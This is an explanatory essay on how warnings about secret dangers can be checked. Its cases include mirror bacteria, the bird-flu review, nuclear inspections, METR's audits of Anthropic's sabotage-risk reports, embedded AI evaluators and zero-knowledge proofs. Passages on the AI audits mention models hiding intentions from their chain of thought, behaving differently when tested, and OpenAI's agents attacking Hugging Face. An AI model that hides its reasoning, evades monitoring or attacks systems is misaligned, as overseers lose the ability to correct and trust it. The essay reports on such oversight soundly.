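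They explained the biology that worried them, outlined in general terms how someone might eventually build a mirror bacterium, and described why safeguards such as making it dependent on an artificial nutrient would probably not be enough. They did not provide a working method, and none existed. In the technical report, they explained why they published. Success within ten years would take an effort comparable to the Human Genome Project, with many skilled scientists, a large budget and free access to specialised supplies. A reckless or malicious group would struggle to manage that alone, but well-meaning scientists and funders might help such a project along without realising the danger. The authors expected publication to make this much less likely.

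Because the reasons were public, other people could see where they were weak. The American Association of Immunologists (AAI, 2025) listed several open questions in its summary for members. Some parts of the immune system depend less on the handedness of molecules and might still respond, and nobody knew whether the cells that swallow and kill bacteria could do the same to mirror bacteria. Readers could also check other people's accounts of the warning against the original. Ireland (2026), in *Danger in the mirror*, described the scientists as warning of an "existential risk to humanity". Adamala and colleagues had written, more cautiously, that they could not rule out lethal infections across a substantial fraction of plant and animal species, including humans.

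### What they asked for and what followed

Adamala and colleagues recommended that nobody create mirror organisms unless compelling evidence emerged that they would not be extraordinarily dangerous. They wanted authorities to forbid research aimed at creating mirror bacteria and funders to say they would not pay for it. They also proposed that nobody make a complete mirror genome or a complete set of mirror proteins, both of which are steps toward mirror bacteria. They suggested considering whether to monitor purchases of certain mirror-image building blocks. They did not want new limits on research into individual mirror molecules, some of which could be used as long-lasting drugs, and they thought most work on synthetic cells should continue.

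B's director would have found this letter much easier to answer than the researcher's. It identified what to stop and what to leave alone, and he could have judged from the published reasons whether the line was in the right place. WHO reported that some scientists would draw it earlier, at a mirror-image version of the ribosome, the part of a cell that assembles proteins.

Funders responded quickly. Open Philanthropy, which had helped pay for the original work, joined the Sloan, Packard and Moore foundations and the entrepreneur Patrick Collison in supporting a new organisation to coordinate the scientific response. That organisation, the Mirror Biology Dialogues Fund, has reported on a conference in Paris about the risks and a technical workshop in Manchester, and supported a workshop at the US National Academies. By February 2026 WHO had published its own explanation, saying that mirror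 life could plausibly cause catastrophic harm, and offered governments its existing guidance on dangerous research. Both WHO and the UN Secretary-General's Scientific Advisory Board were following the science. This is a lot of attention in 14 months, but it falls short of the legal restrictions the authors had asked governments to consider.

Taylor's question about money applies here too. The fund's director, James Smith, co-wrote the article, and his organisation exists because people took the warning seriously. But several of his co-authors were arguing against something they had wanted to build, which is a good reason to think they were not just promoting their own work. In any case, a sceptical immunologist doesn't have to weigh their motives, because she can test their claims about the immune system.

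Publishing also gave people in biosecurity an example to discuss. A reader of the forum post observed that outsiders had previously had to trust experts who couldn't explain their worst fears, and could now look at one such fear in detail. Another replied that some public examples already existed, such as the debate over experiments that make viruses more dangerous. The mirror bacteria example helps people understand why a biologist might want to stop a line of research. It is much weaker evidence for any particular secret danger, because a threat from mirror bacteria doesn't show that some other technique is dangerous.

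### Why publication was possible

The authors thought mirror life was probably at least ten years away, and scientists following the field have since suggested ten to thirty years, or possibly less. An adversary who read the article in 2024 still faced years of expensive work that nobody had done before. As the technology improves, the same information becomes more useful to an adversary and there is less time to act on it, which weakens the usual argument for waiting, that a secret can always come out later. If the authors had waited ten years, they might have had to choose between a dangerous disclosure and an unexplained warning.

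It helped that few people had much to lose. Only some researchers had begun early work on mirror organisms, and chemists could make useful mirror molecules without them. *Researchers Call for Global Discussion About Possible Risks from Mirror Bacteria*, a press release from the J. Craig Venter Institute, whose founder was one of the authors, puts the group in nine countries. A secret group could have included those 38 people, but not every funder and laboratory that might later take a step towards mirror life, nor the people who would bear the risk. WHO noted that the harm might fall disproportionately on poorer countries, which the authors had invited to help decide what to do.

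In Nonlinear's formula, publication raised B, the gain from better preparation, and barely changed H, the help to bad actors. The researcher with the cheap route can't expect the same result. A handful of people could use her method within months, so H would rise as soon as she published. Laboratories A, B and C would also have to give up a line of work that improves their products.

The secret reasons for expecting AGI soon are a less obvious case. Disclosing them may be less safe than disclosure was for mirror bacteria, even though building AGI also takes a great deal of money and skill. The biologists expected most people capable of building a mirror bacterium to stop once they understood the danger. Many people capable of building AGI are already trying to, and a good argument that it is close could encourage them to go faster.

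## Letting independent examiners see the reasons

Someone who can't safely publish her reasons may be able to show them to a few people whom others trust. The researcher with the cheap route could take her method to two or three experts who work for none of the three laboratories and have nothing to gain from either answer. They would read it in confidence, look for mistakes and write to the directors themselves. Their letter would stand out from the others in the pile on the desk of A's director, because its signers had seen the evidence and could have said that it was poor. Something similar happened in 2008, when the discoverer of a serious internet flaw won over several sceptics by briefing them privately.

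The directors and the researcher would both have to trust the examiner, but the directors would not have to trust the researcher, and she would not have to make her reasons public.

### What an examiner needs

An examiner must be competent enough to find a mistake if there is one, and for a new method only a few dozen people may qualify. The examiner must also be independent, so neither the warner nor anyone who stands to lose from the warning should choose the examiner, pay them or be able to punish them for an unwelcome answer. Finally, the examiner needs full access to the evidence, because someone who reads only a selection is partly relying on whoever selected it.

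Examiners must be free to disagree in public, since their approval means little if they could only approve or say nothing. Recipients also have to know that these conditions hold. If C is in another country, its director may not care what an expert chosen by A's government thinks.

It is hard to meet all the conditions at once. The people best able to judge a new technique usually work in the field and hope to keep working in it. The owner of a secret can refuse to show it to anyone, so examiners often see it only after signing a contract on the owner's terms.

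A good examiner can confirm that a danger is real and also give specific advice, such as telling B's director which two of his forty projects to close. That advice would help the director, but it would also tell other readers where to look.

### Intelligence about nuclear violations

A government that catches another country breaking a nuclear agreement often wants to say so but fears revealing how it found out. A satellite photograph shows the target what the satellite can see, and a copied document may lead back to the person who copied it. Scholars had long valued international organisations for making information more widely available. *The Disclosure Dilemma* (Carnegie and Carson, 2019) argued that a properly equipped organisation can also help by keeping secrets, because it can analyse sensitive intelligence and act on it without passing it around.

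They studied the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that countries are not diverting nuclear material to weapons. The IAEA has an advantage over a panel of readers because it employs inspectors. If a tip concerns a particular building, the inspectors can ask to visit it, and what they find can serve as evidence without the tip. Other countries then don't have to rely on an intelligence service's word, which matters after the intelligence failures over Iraq's weapons.

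Carnegie and Carson compiled new data on intelligence disclosures and analysed all known cases of nuclear proliferation. They found that when the IAEA became better at protecting intelligence, member states shared more of it and the number of undeclared nuclear facilities fell. The increase in sharing is the stronger evidence, because their theory predicts it directly. The fall in undeclared facilities is harder to attribute to better protection of intelligence, since a country deciding whether to build a secret plant also considers its enemies, its allies and the cost.

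Nobody picks the IAEA for a particular case, so an accuser can't choose a sympathetic examiner. But the agency sees only the intelligence that governments choose to share. Carnegie and Carson recognised that this gives well-informed states subtle leverage. Such a state could report a rival and say nothing about an ally. The agency can publish its inspectors' findings but has to protect the intelligence that prompted the inspections, and this secrecy conflicts with the openness people expect of international organisations.

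Acton (2014), in *International Verification and Intelligence*, considered sharing intelligence critical to checking arms-control agreements, while accepting that it creates risks for both the verifying organisation and the agencies that supply the intelligence. One of those risks is a loss of trust. According to Hibbs (2012), in *Intel Inside*, specialists had spent a decade changing the design of the IAEA's inspection system without explaining the changes to outsiders, including the agency's own member states, which receive its judgements. A government that dislikes a finding can more easily reject it if nobody has explained how the agency works.

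### The bird-flu papers

In October 2011, Ron Fouchier's team in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's in Wisconsin submitted papers on H5N1 bird flu to *Science* and *Nature*. Each team had modified the virus so that it could spread through the air between ferrets, which flu researchers use as a stand-in for people. CIDRAP News' *NSABB reverses recommendation on H5N1 studies* describes Kawaoka's virus as a hybrid that combined one H5N1 protein with genes from an H1N1 virus. It spread between the ferrets but killed none of them.

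The examiner was the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), which advises the US government on research that could be misused. The government set up the board, so neither the scientists nor the journals chose it. In December it recommended withholding key details of both studies in case someone used them to create and release a highly dangerous virus, according to CIDRAP News' *NSABB wants clarifications in Fouchier's H5N1 manuscript*.

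Withholding the details would also have kept them from people with good reasons to want them, such as laboratories monitoring wild viruses for the same changes. Those people would have needed a way to apply for the full papers, like the tiered access that biosecurity researchers later set up for AI-designed proteins, but no adequate system existed. More than three months after its first recommendation, the board still said that better ways of communicating such research were urgently needed, CIDRAP News reported.

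MDedge reported that the World Health Organization had meanwhile convened its own panel of reviewers in February 2012, and that this panel instead supported full publication.

The NSABB met again on 29 and 30 March to consider revised manuscripts. By then it also had clarifications from the authors, advice from influenza specialists, unpublished data on the disease and "relevant security information", according to the official statement reproduced in Center for Vaccine Ethics and Policy's *NIH Statement* (2012). In NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012), the board unanimously recommended publishing Kawaoka's paper in full. It also voted 12 to 6 for communicating Fouchier's data, methods and conclusions after further scientific review and revision.

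Both the manuscripts and the evidence had changed since December, so the board's change of mind doesn't show that it was wrong then. But outsiders couldn't judge how much the change in evidence mattered, because part of it was secret. They had to trust the board's account of why it changed its mind, just as they had trusted its original advice.

The board published its disagreement. CTV News reported that the majority thought nobody could misuse the information in the near term, and that the board's report had a section setting out the views of the six who voted against. Knowing that a third of the examiners objected, and roughly why, helps a reader more than hearing only that a committee approved. The board could only make recommendations, which went to the head of the National Institutes of Health and the health secretary, whose department would then consult the rest of the government.

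### Reading what an AI company has blacked out

Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI models, publishes reports on the risks its models pose but removes some passages first. The researcher wants people to act on her evidence of a danger, whereas Anthropic wants people to be reassured by its evidence that a danger is small. Readers of its reports need to know whether the missing passages would change that conclusion.

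In August 2025 Anthropic gave METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a non-profit that tests AI systems, an unredacted draft of a report arguing that there was very little risk of Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 acting on their own in ways that contributed to a catastrophe. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) examined the scope of the redactions, whether the stated reasons for them were sound, whether they struck a fair balance between the company's interests and the public's, and whether the hidden text was material to any of METR's substantive disagreements with the report.

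METR found the redactions small and reasonable. Only two items mattered to its assessment: an estimate of how much more computation Opus 4 represented than its predecessor, and some details of how Opus 4.1 differed from Opus 4. METR agreed that Anthropic should withhold both, but advised the company to summarise them. Readers of the public version can now see that Anthropic shared this information with METR. But METR couldn't directly verify the estimate, so its readers still relied partly on Anthropic's word.

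METR's questions were probably more useful than its check of the redactions. It sent Anthropic a list of assumptions to confirm, including some about the model's chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. If training penalises a model for writing down bad intentions, it may learn to leave them out and become harder to monitor. Anthropic first replied that its training had put negligible pressure of this kind on the chain of thought. METR asked for details, which someone who had seen only the public version would have had no reason to do. Anthropic then investigated further, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report.

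METR also wanted to interview employees who had not seen the company's answers, in case those answers were misleading. Anthropic advertised internally for volunteers and let METR contact them privately. By the time of publication METR had interviewed one, who said nothing substantially inconsistent with the answers. This is reassuring, but a single interview is a weak test of whether the answers were misleading.

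In early 2026 METR repeated the exercise for a later model. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) examined five redacted passages and found that none had much influence on its conclusions. Anthropic had justified four of the redactions as protecting intellectual property and one as protecting public safety. METR thought that one of those four passages was commercially sensitive but contained no intellectual property, and that Anthropic could release part of another passage with little downside. This kind of check would catch a firm that passed off trade secrets as public dangers, but Anthropic had mostly acknowledged that its reasons were commercial.

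The materiality test applies only to gaps that the company has marked. METR said that Anthropic had privately told it various things that were not in Anthropic's report, and that METR had not reviewed whether it was appropriate to leave them out. For example, Anthropic had scanned its training tasks for anything that might reward a model for seeking power, but the report did not mention that the scan had failed on 4% of them. Staff had made a basic check of those tasks by hand, which substantially reduced METR's uncertainty.

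METR has been willing to disagree in public. In May 2026 METR (2026) reviewed a report in which Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of catastrophe from its models automating research, and said that the report did not adequately support this conclusion. Anthropic had relied on a small staff survey and had counted a missing answer as a no. METR still agreed with the conclusion, because of its own tests and because nobody had publicly reported the model automating research in an important field.

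In its review of the later model, METR said it was more confident because the public had already been using the model for weeks without a major incident. An examiner judging an unreleased model, or the researcher's untried method, would not have that kind of public evidence.

Anthropic chose METR for these reviews. Under a confidentiality agreement, Anthropic could inspect the 2025 text before publication, but it made no changes. Companies had more control in a later pilot project that covered several of them. According to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), any company could withdraw without public notice until it had approved the use of its private information, so one that disliked a draft could have left without readers knowing it had taken part. Companies could also remove or anonymise private information, and METR disclosed such changes only if it judged them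 highly relevant to its conclusions about risk. METR acknowledged that it had not designed the pilot to provide robust accountability.

### Examiners inside the building

In September 2026, after details emerged about how OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI promised to let outside evaluators work inside their companies. Dario Amodei of Anthropic said these "embedded" evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". Sam Altman promised them "employee-like access" at OpenAI.

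In negotiations, both companies were seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish as late as 5 October, according to two people quoted anonymously in Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*. The companies feared that evaluators would take trade secrets to rivals. Anthropic said this did not accurately describe all its discussions, and OpenAI said it was not seeking approval rights over whole reports.

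Ten days later Anthropic announced that six METR employees had company hardware, office space and access to internal systems. Reuters' *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* describes three tiers of access, with METR in the highest and SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, in the lowest. On 16 November OpenAI, which like Anthropic chose its own evaluators, named four organisations in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo, which studies whether AI models deceive their developers, published some of its terms, which Mowshowitz (2026) quoted at length in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

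| Evaluator and company | What it may see | What it may publish |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Roughly what the company's own risk teams see, but not customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture | Its findings, without approval. Anthropic can require narrow redactions, which METR can question in public |
| SecureBio at Anthropic | Material for a narrow investigation, at present the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in a risk report | Only what Anthropic approves |
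| Apollo at OpenAI | Selected models, training data, test results and monitoring records, over four months | Two reports. OpenAI can request redactions of confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavourable |

METR's terms and SecureBio's differ so much that readers can learn little from the label "embedded evaluator". If SecureBio publishes a favourable review, readers can't tell whether Anthropic would have approved an unfavourable one. Anthropic has said it will consider giving SecureBio more freedom after its current review.

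Critics say OpenAI's programme falls well short of what Altman promised. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, said in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four organisations seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal messages. If an employee who is not on an approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before discussing anything substantive with them. OpenAI replied that no standards for this kind of work exist yet, that evaluators can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

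Another of Apollo's terms limits when it can publish what employees say. Suppose an engineer mentions that the system monitoring a model's behaviour was switched off for a week. Apollo can't publish this unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it by other means. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how it limits Apollo's conclusions. Readers would then know that something was missing, though not what the engineer said. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls the right to describe such limits "meta-transparency" and treats it as essential to the arrangement.

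Mowshowitz welcomed the programme because OpenAI had started it voluntarily, and he thought the company had picked good evaluators. He still concluded that the programme did not meet Altman's commitment, and he worried that OpenAI was backing away from that commitment. We can't tell whether he is right until we see what OpenAI asks Apollo to remove from an unfavourable report.

### Employees who can't speak publicly

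An employee may know about a danger that the company has not shown to any examiner. DeepMind's London staff, whose contracts restrict what they can say, might be in this position. They need someone outside the company who is allowed to hear their concerns.

In June 2024 a group of current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They asked AI companies not to enforce agreements that forbid criticism about risks. They also wanted an anonymous way to raise concerns with a company's board, regulators and an independent organisation with relevant expertise. Until such a process existed, they wanted to remain free to go public. They accepted that companies could protect their trade secrets.

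California's SB 53, which became law in September 2025, gives some employees a way to show independent examiners their reasons for concern. It forbids developers of the most advanced AI models from punishing certain employees for telling the state's attorney general or a federal authority about a serious danger to the public, and a contract can't remove that protection. The largest developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel. For reports to the government, the legislature chose the examiner and the employee decides what to disclose, so the company controls neither. The public learns much less, because the attorney general's annual summary of these reports is anonymous and aggregated.

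The law protects only employees whose work involves assessing or managing the risk of serious safety incidents. An engineer elsewhere in the company who found the same evidence would have to rely on more general whistleblower laws, and DeepMind's staff in London can't count on a Californian statute. An attorney general's office employs mostly lawyers, whereas the letter called for concerns to reach people with technical expertise.

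But an attorney general can act without persuading anyone else first. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that California sued OpenAI in November 2026, and that Attorney General Rob Bonta described the Hugging Face attack as one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control". The lawsuit suggests that his office would be willing to use a confidential report from an employee, although nothing in the article suggests that this case began with one.

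An examiner inside a company can also ask whether anyone has complained. METR asked Anthropic this in 2025 and recorded the company's answer that it had received no reports of sabotage-related breaches of its safety policy. That answer came from the employer and could not cover employees who had decided to keep quiet.

### Who examines the examiner

An examiner who depends on a company, most obviously for money, may become reluctant to criticise it, even if nobody asks for a favour. Anthropic's first choice of embedded evaluator was Accenture, whose AI business, Faculty, is leading the work. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic is paying for the work directly and that the two firms have run a joint business group under a partnership announced in December 2025. Evaluators had published an open letter arguing against such ties.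 More than 200 researchers have signed their conditions, which include independent control of findings and protection from retaliation.

Separate funding helps but doesn't remove the dependence. Rumman Chowdhury, a former US science envoy for AI, told Reuters that evaluators know their privileged access "comes at a cost". METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety non-profit, were unusually frank about this after investigating the Hugging Face attack. They had planned to spend two days at OpenAI but needed six, spread over three visits. OpenAI supplied a more complete set of records only on the last visit, after the investigators had pointed out gaps. They stood by their findings and praised the access they eventually got, but said the risk of discouraging companies from inviting outsiders in after a serious incident had influenced how they drafted, edited and redacted the report.

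That is a sensible concern for an organisation that hopes to investigate the next incident, but it can also lead an honest examiner to soften its findings. The bird-flu board did not have to worry about being invited back, because the scientists had no say in its future. Neither the September promises nor the White House accord that AI executives signed later that month gives AI evaluators the same security.

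Examiners can be independent and still share the mistakes of the people they examine, especially if they all trained in the same small field. METR's main disagreement in its 2026 sabotage review was that Anthropic's tests might mean less if the model could tell it was being tested. An outside evaluator's own tests have the same weakness, so adding a second evaluator from the same field may not help much. When the two bird-flu panels disagreed, governments could at least see that the answer depended partly on which panel they asked.

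Adding examiners also adds people who can leak. Conjecture's formula roughly estimates the risk. If six people know a secret and each is 95% reliable, they have a 74% chance of keeping it. Admitting six examiners of the same reliability lowers this to 54%. If a hundred people at a company already know and each is 99% reliable, six more lower the chance only from 37% to 34%. A few outsiders therefore add less risk for an AI company with a large staff than for the researcher, at least if they are as discreet as the company's own employees.

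An examiner also becomes a target for attackers. METR disclosed in August 2026 that attackers had stolen a key to some public AI models and later probed its publicly accessible systems, though it believed they had not reached anything sensitive. Companies can reduce the risk by having examiners work on company premises and hardware. Some other precautions that companies have discussed would weaken the examination. For example, having employees watch the examiners work might prevent a theft, but it would also discourage an engineer from telling the examiners that something was wrong.

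## Proving that a danger exists without showing how it works

Every examiner who reads the researcher's method is another person who could leak it, and the directors still have to take the examiner's word. For some kinds of claim, cryptography avoids both problems by letting the researcher keep the evidence entirely to herself. A hash commitment would let her prove in a few years that she already had the evidence today. A zero-knowledge proof would convince people now that a particular statement is true without telling them why.

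### Committing to a document

A hash function is a public procedure that turns a file of any length into a short code. The same file always produces the same code, but changing even one comma produces a completely different one. With a good hash function, nobody has a practical way to recover the file from the code or to find two files that share a code. The researcher can therefore write down her method, publish the document's code and keep the document secret. If she releases the document in three years, anyone can run the function on it and check the result against the published code to confirm that she hasn't changed it.

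The code hides the document only if nobody can guess what the document says. Suppose she commits to the name of the project at B that worries her most. B's director can run the function on the names of all forty projects and see which code matches hers. To prevent this, she adds a long string of random characters to the name before hashing it, and releases the string later along with the name.

Anthropic used commitments of this kind in April 2026 for software flaws found by its model Claude Mythos Preview, which it had released only to selected partners. Over 99% of the flaws still had no fix, so describing them would have helped attackers. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) discussed some of them in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities* without naming the software. They acknowledged that this made their claims hard to verify, and printed hash codes for the documents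 they withheld. They promised to release each document within 135 days of reporting the flaw to the people responsible for the software.

As they pointed out, a commitment proves nothing about what the files contain, and "they could be empty". It gives the warner a reason to be honest, because she will be embarrassed at the deadline if the files are empty. But A's director has to decide before then, and a crank who believes in his discovery will commit to it just as readily.

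A warner can also cheat by committing to many documents and releasing only the ones that turn out well. Someone who commits to ten contradictory forecasts will probably have a good one to show. A public list of every commitment makes this much harder. Anthropic keeps such a list, which had 7,349 entries on 2 November (Anthropic, 2026). Each entry starts as a code and a date. Anthropic adds the severity of the flaw after reporting it, and names the software when the disclosure period ends. If the company withdraws an entry, the code stays on the list, marked as withdrawn. The dates come from Anthropic's own records and can be earlier than the day the code was published, which is the only date an outsider can be sure of.

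Most of the evidence that these flaws are real comes from people who have seen them. By November, outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 of the findings and confirmed 94%. Anthropic had reported 5,087 flaws to the software's maintainers and knew of fixes for 629.

### Convincing someone without telling them why

In the 1980s the computer scientists Goldwasser, Micali and Rackoff introduced a type of proof that reveals nothing except that a claim is true (Philippe, Barak and Glaser, 2015). In a simple example, Ruth has a red ball and a green ball that are otherwise identical, and Tom, who is colour-blind, doubts that they differ. He holds one in each hand, puts both behind his back, decides at random whether to swap them, and shows them again. Ruth then says whether he swapped them. If the balls were the same colour, she would have to guess and would be right half the time. By guessing,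 she would get 20 answers in a row right about once in a million attempts.

Cryptographers require three things of such a procedure. An honest Ruth must be able to convince Tom (completeness), a dishonest Ruth must almost certainly fail (soundness), and Tom must learn nothing except that her claim is true (zero knowledge). Tom never finds out which ball is red. He already knows whether he swapped the balls, so he could have written out Ruth's correct answers himself.

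A recording of the exchange wouldn't convince anyone else, because Ruth and Tom might have agreed on the swaps beforehand. This could suit the researcher, because if she convinced A's director in a live exchange, he would have no proof to show an adversary. But she would have to repeat the exchange with every recipient. To convince the public, she would need a proof that anyone can check without talking to her, and that proof would convince adversaries too. One common way to make such a proof is to replace Tom's random choices with the output of a hash function, which the prover can't control.

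The claim can also be about a computer program. Trail of Bits' *We beat Google’s zero-knowledge proof of quantum cryptanalysis* gives the example of a program that adds two secret numbers. If someone enters 2 and 3, the proof shows that the program ran correctly and produced 5, but not whether the numbers were 2 and 3 or 1 and 4. If the program instead tests a secret recipe, the same kind of proof shows that the recipe passed.

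Software flaws suit this method well. Announcing a flaw alerts attackers, but the software's maker may ignore an analyst who reports it privately. *Cheesecloth* (Cuéllar, Harris and colleagues, 2023) describes a tool that runs a public program step by step on a secret input and proves that the input makes the program do something forbidden. In tests on three programs, the proof took less than four minutes for a small image converter and 82 minutes for FFmpeg, which many browsers and video services use. It took almost 37 hours for Heartbleed, a flaw in the encryption software OpenSSL that let attackers read other people's passwords from a server's memory.

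For Heartbleed, the researchers first had to define a leak. They marked where a password enters the program and where data leaves for the network, and counted a leak whenever data from one user's connection went out on another's. Anyone relying on the proof has to read those marks and agree that they describe something bad. The proof also reveals a little about the attack, such as an upper limit on the number of steps it takes. All three flaws were already public and widely fixed, so the trials showed that the method worked, but nobody had to act on a secret warning.

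### Google's hidden circuit

In March 2026, Google Quantum AI used the method for a new result on elliptic-curve cryptography, which protects Bitcoin, Ethereum and much web traffic. Each user has a public key and a private key, and an ordinary computer can't work out the private key from the public one in any reasonable time. A large enough quantum computer could do it with an algorithm that Peter Shor published in 1994, but nobody has built such a computer.

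The size of the machine needed depends on the circuit, the sequence of elementary operations it carries out. Its memory is measured in logical qubits, each made of hundreds of physical qubits so that the machine can correct errors. The running time depends mainly on the number of Toffoli gates, a particularly demanding operation. Babbush, Zalcman and colleagues (2026), in *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities*, claimed to have one circuit that needs at most 1,200 logical qubits and 90 million Toffoli gates, and another that needs at most 1,450 and 70 million. They estimated that a machine with fewer than 500,000 physical qubits could run either circuit, compared with about nine million in an earlier design. If it did part of the work in advance, it could find a private key 9 to 12 minutes after receiving the matching public key. Bitcoin takes about ten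 minutes on average to record a payment, so a thief might be able to redirect the money before the payment is recorded.

The group had published its full circuits for breaking RSA, another widely used form of encryption. This time it feared giving attackers a blueprint. Saying nothing would also have been risky, because developers who overestimated the difficulty of an attack might put off replacing their cryptography. In *Safeguarding cryptocurrency by disclosing quantum vulnerabilities responsibly*, Babbush and Neven (2026) also argued that cryptocurrencies depend on public confidence, so publishing an unfounded estimate can itself amount to an attack. They discussed the disclosure with the US government and urged other research teams to follow their example.

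Google kept the circuit private and published a program that checks it. The program does four things:

1. It computes a hash of the circuit and publishes the code, which ties Google to that circuit.
2. It generates 9,024 test inputs from the contents of the circuit.
3. It simulates the circuit on every input and compares the results with the correct answers.
4. It counts the qubits and gates and stops if either exceeds the stated limit.

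The proof shows that the program ran to the end on some circuit with that hash. An ordinary computer can run the program because Google restricted its circuits to a type that can be simulated without a quantum computer.

Generating the inputs from the circuit stops a cheat from choosing questions that a bad circuit happens to get right. If a circuit gives the wrong answer on more than 1% of inputs, the chance that it passes every test is at most

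(1 − 0.01)⁹⁰²⁴ ≈ 2⁻¹³⁰

A thousand tests would be too few. A circuit that bad would pass them about once in 23,000 attempts, and a cheat could keep changing some trivial detail of the circuit, getting a fresh set of questions each time, until one version passed. A computer could easily make 23,000 attempts, but it could never make 2¹³⁰.

### What the proof covers

The program doesn't test the whole attack. It tests a single step, the addition of two points on the curve, which accounts for most of the cost. Babbush and colleagues calculated the total number of gates from published techniques:

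T = (P + 3 × 2ʷ) × (2n/w − 4)

Here P is the number of gates in one point addition, n is the length of the key in bits (256), and w is the number of bits the circuit handles at a time (16). The last bracket comes to 28, so the attack needs 28 additions. With P at 2.7 million, the total is about 81 million gates, a little below the 90 million they announced. The attack needs 16 more qubits of memory than a single addition does.

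| | Version with fewer qubits | Version with fewer gates |
|---|---|---|
| Proved for one addition | 1,175 qubits, 2.7 million gates | 1,425 qubits, 2.1 million gates |
| Calculated for the whole attack | 1,191 qubits, 81 million gates | 1,441 qubits, 64 million gates |
| Announced limits | 1,200 qubits, 90 million gates | 1,450 qubits, 70 million gates |

Only the first row rests on the proof. *Recommending Post-Quantum Native Design Under Epistemic Duress*, by the cryptography firm Symbolic Software, lists what the proof leaves open. The proof would not catch a mistake elsewhere in the attack, and Babbush and colleagues did not spell out how small errors in 28 successive additions would combine. The figure of 500,000 physical qubits assumes that the hardware makes at most about one error in a thousand operations, which engineers have achieved only on small machines. The proof also does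 not show when anyone will build a large machine, which is what the owner of a Bitcoin wallet most wants to know.

Symbolic Software also objected that outsiders can confirm the claim Google chose but can't look for mistakes or improvements in the circuit. It still advised its clients to design new systems to withstand quantum computers. Acting too early would leave them with larger keys and extra engineering, while waiting too long could let attackers forge signatures and read traffic they had recorded years earlier. The clients could take this advice without seeing the circuit because replacements for elliptic-curve cryptography already exist. B's director can't do the same, because he needs to know something about the researcher's method to choose which projects to close.

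The published numbers are themselves informative. Trail of Bits compared Google's qubit count with earlier designs and identified a problem that Google must have solved if it based its circuit on one of them. This doesn't break the zero-knowledge guarantee, which is only that the proof reveals nothing beyond the claim. Google's claim included how good its circuit was, which a competitor could use as a target.

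### The forged proof

About two weeks after Google's announcement, the computer-security firm Trail of Bits published a proof that appeared to beat Google's result on every measure. The firm claimed a circuit with 1,164 qubits, less than half as many total operations as Google's, and no Toffoli gates. Google's original software accepted the proof.

The firm had no such circuit, but it had found faults in Google's checking program. One fault let resource-intensive gates go uncounted, so the program counted zero when the firm's circuit used about six million. Another allowed operations that no quantum computer could perform. A specialist would have been suspicious of a count of zero, but the firm could have used the same faults to claim a believable number.

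Google repaired the program, and Babbush and colleagues issued a revised version of their paper on 15 April. Trail of Bits said the forgery did not affect Google's scientific claims. But the original proof could not support those claims, because anyone could have produced an equally convincing one without a working circuit.

Trail of Bits concluded that zero-knowledge proofs "redistribute trust" rather than remove it. People who might have relied on a physicist's opinion rely instead on programming languages, compilers, proof systems and the people who understand them. Babbush and colleagues acknowledged a further weakness in Google's case. The final proof depends on elliptic curves, so someone with a large quantum computer could forge it.

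A's director couldn't have found the faults either and would have needed an expert to look for them. But anyone with the right skills could examine Google's program without seeing the secret or asking permission, and Trail of Bits credited this openness for its discovery. An examiner's mistake is much harder to catch, because others can't see the same evidence.

### Comparing warheads

Under a disarmament treaty, a country might have to show that the object it is about to dismantle is a real nuclear warhead and not a dummy. This is harder to verify than Google's claim. Google could put everything its program needed into a file, but an inspector has to measure the warhead, and the measurements could reveal its design.

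Most proposals for verifying nuclear warheads relied on an information barrier, a device that takes the sensitive measurements but displays only the verdict. Glaser, Barak and Goldston write in *A New Approach to Nuclear Warhead Verification Using a Zero-Knowledge Protocol* that these barriers make inspection equipment more complex and harder to certify. In *A zero-knowledge protocol for nuclear warhead verification* (2014), they proposed a way to avoid recording the secret at all.

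One way to check that an object is a genuine nuclear weapon is to compare it with a reference weapon by sending neutrons through both. The pattern of neutrons that gets through would normally reveal the design. To prevent this, the host country secretly preloads the detectors with the "negative" of that pattern, so that a genuine weapon brings every detector up to the same total. The inspector sees a uniform result if the object matches the reference and a visible difference if it doesn't.

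A dishonest host could load one set of detectors so that a dummy would pass. The inspector therefore chooses at random which set goes with which object, so the cheating fails half the time, as it would with Ruth's coloured balls. Glaser (2015) put the inspector's confidence at 50% after one round and 95% after five.

The idea has worked in a laboratory, where Philippe, Goldston and colleagues (2016) confirmed that two objects were identical without revealing their shape or composition, as described in *A physical zero-knowledge object-comparison system for nuclear warhead verification*. The inspector still needs a reference weapon known to be real. *Nuclear disarmament verification via resonant phenomena*, a later proposal that uses slower neutrons, also relies on a "previously authenticated template". If the host supplies a dummy as the reference, a second dummy will match it. The inspector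 might reduce this risk by choosing the reference from missiles already in service, where a country has good reason to keep working weapons. Despite decades of research, nobody has fully worked out an ideal procedure, according to *Homomorphic inference of deep neural networks for zero-knowledge verification of nuclear warheads*.

### Acting on a list nobody can read

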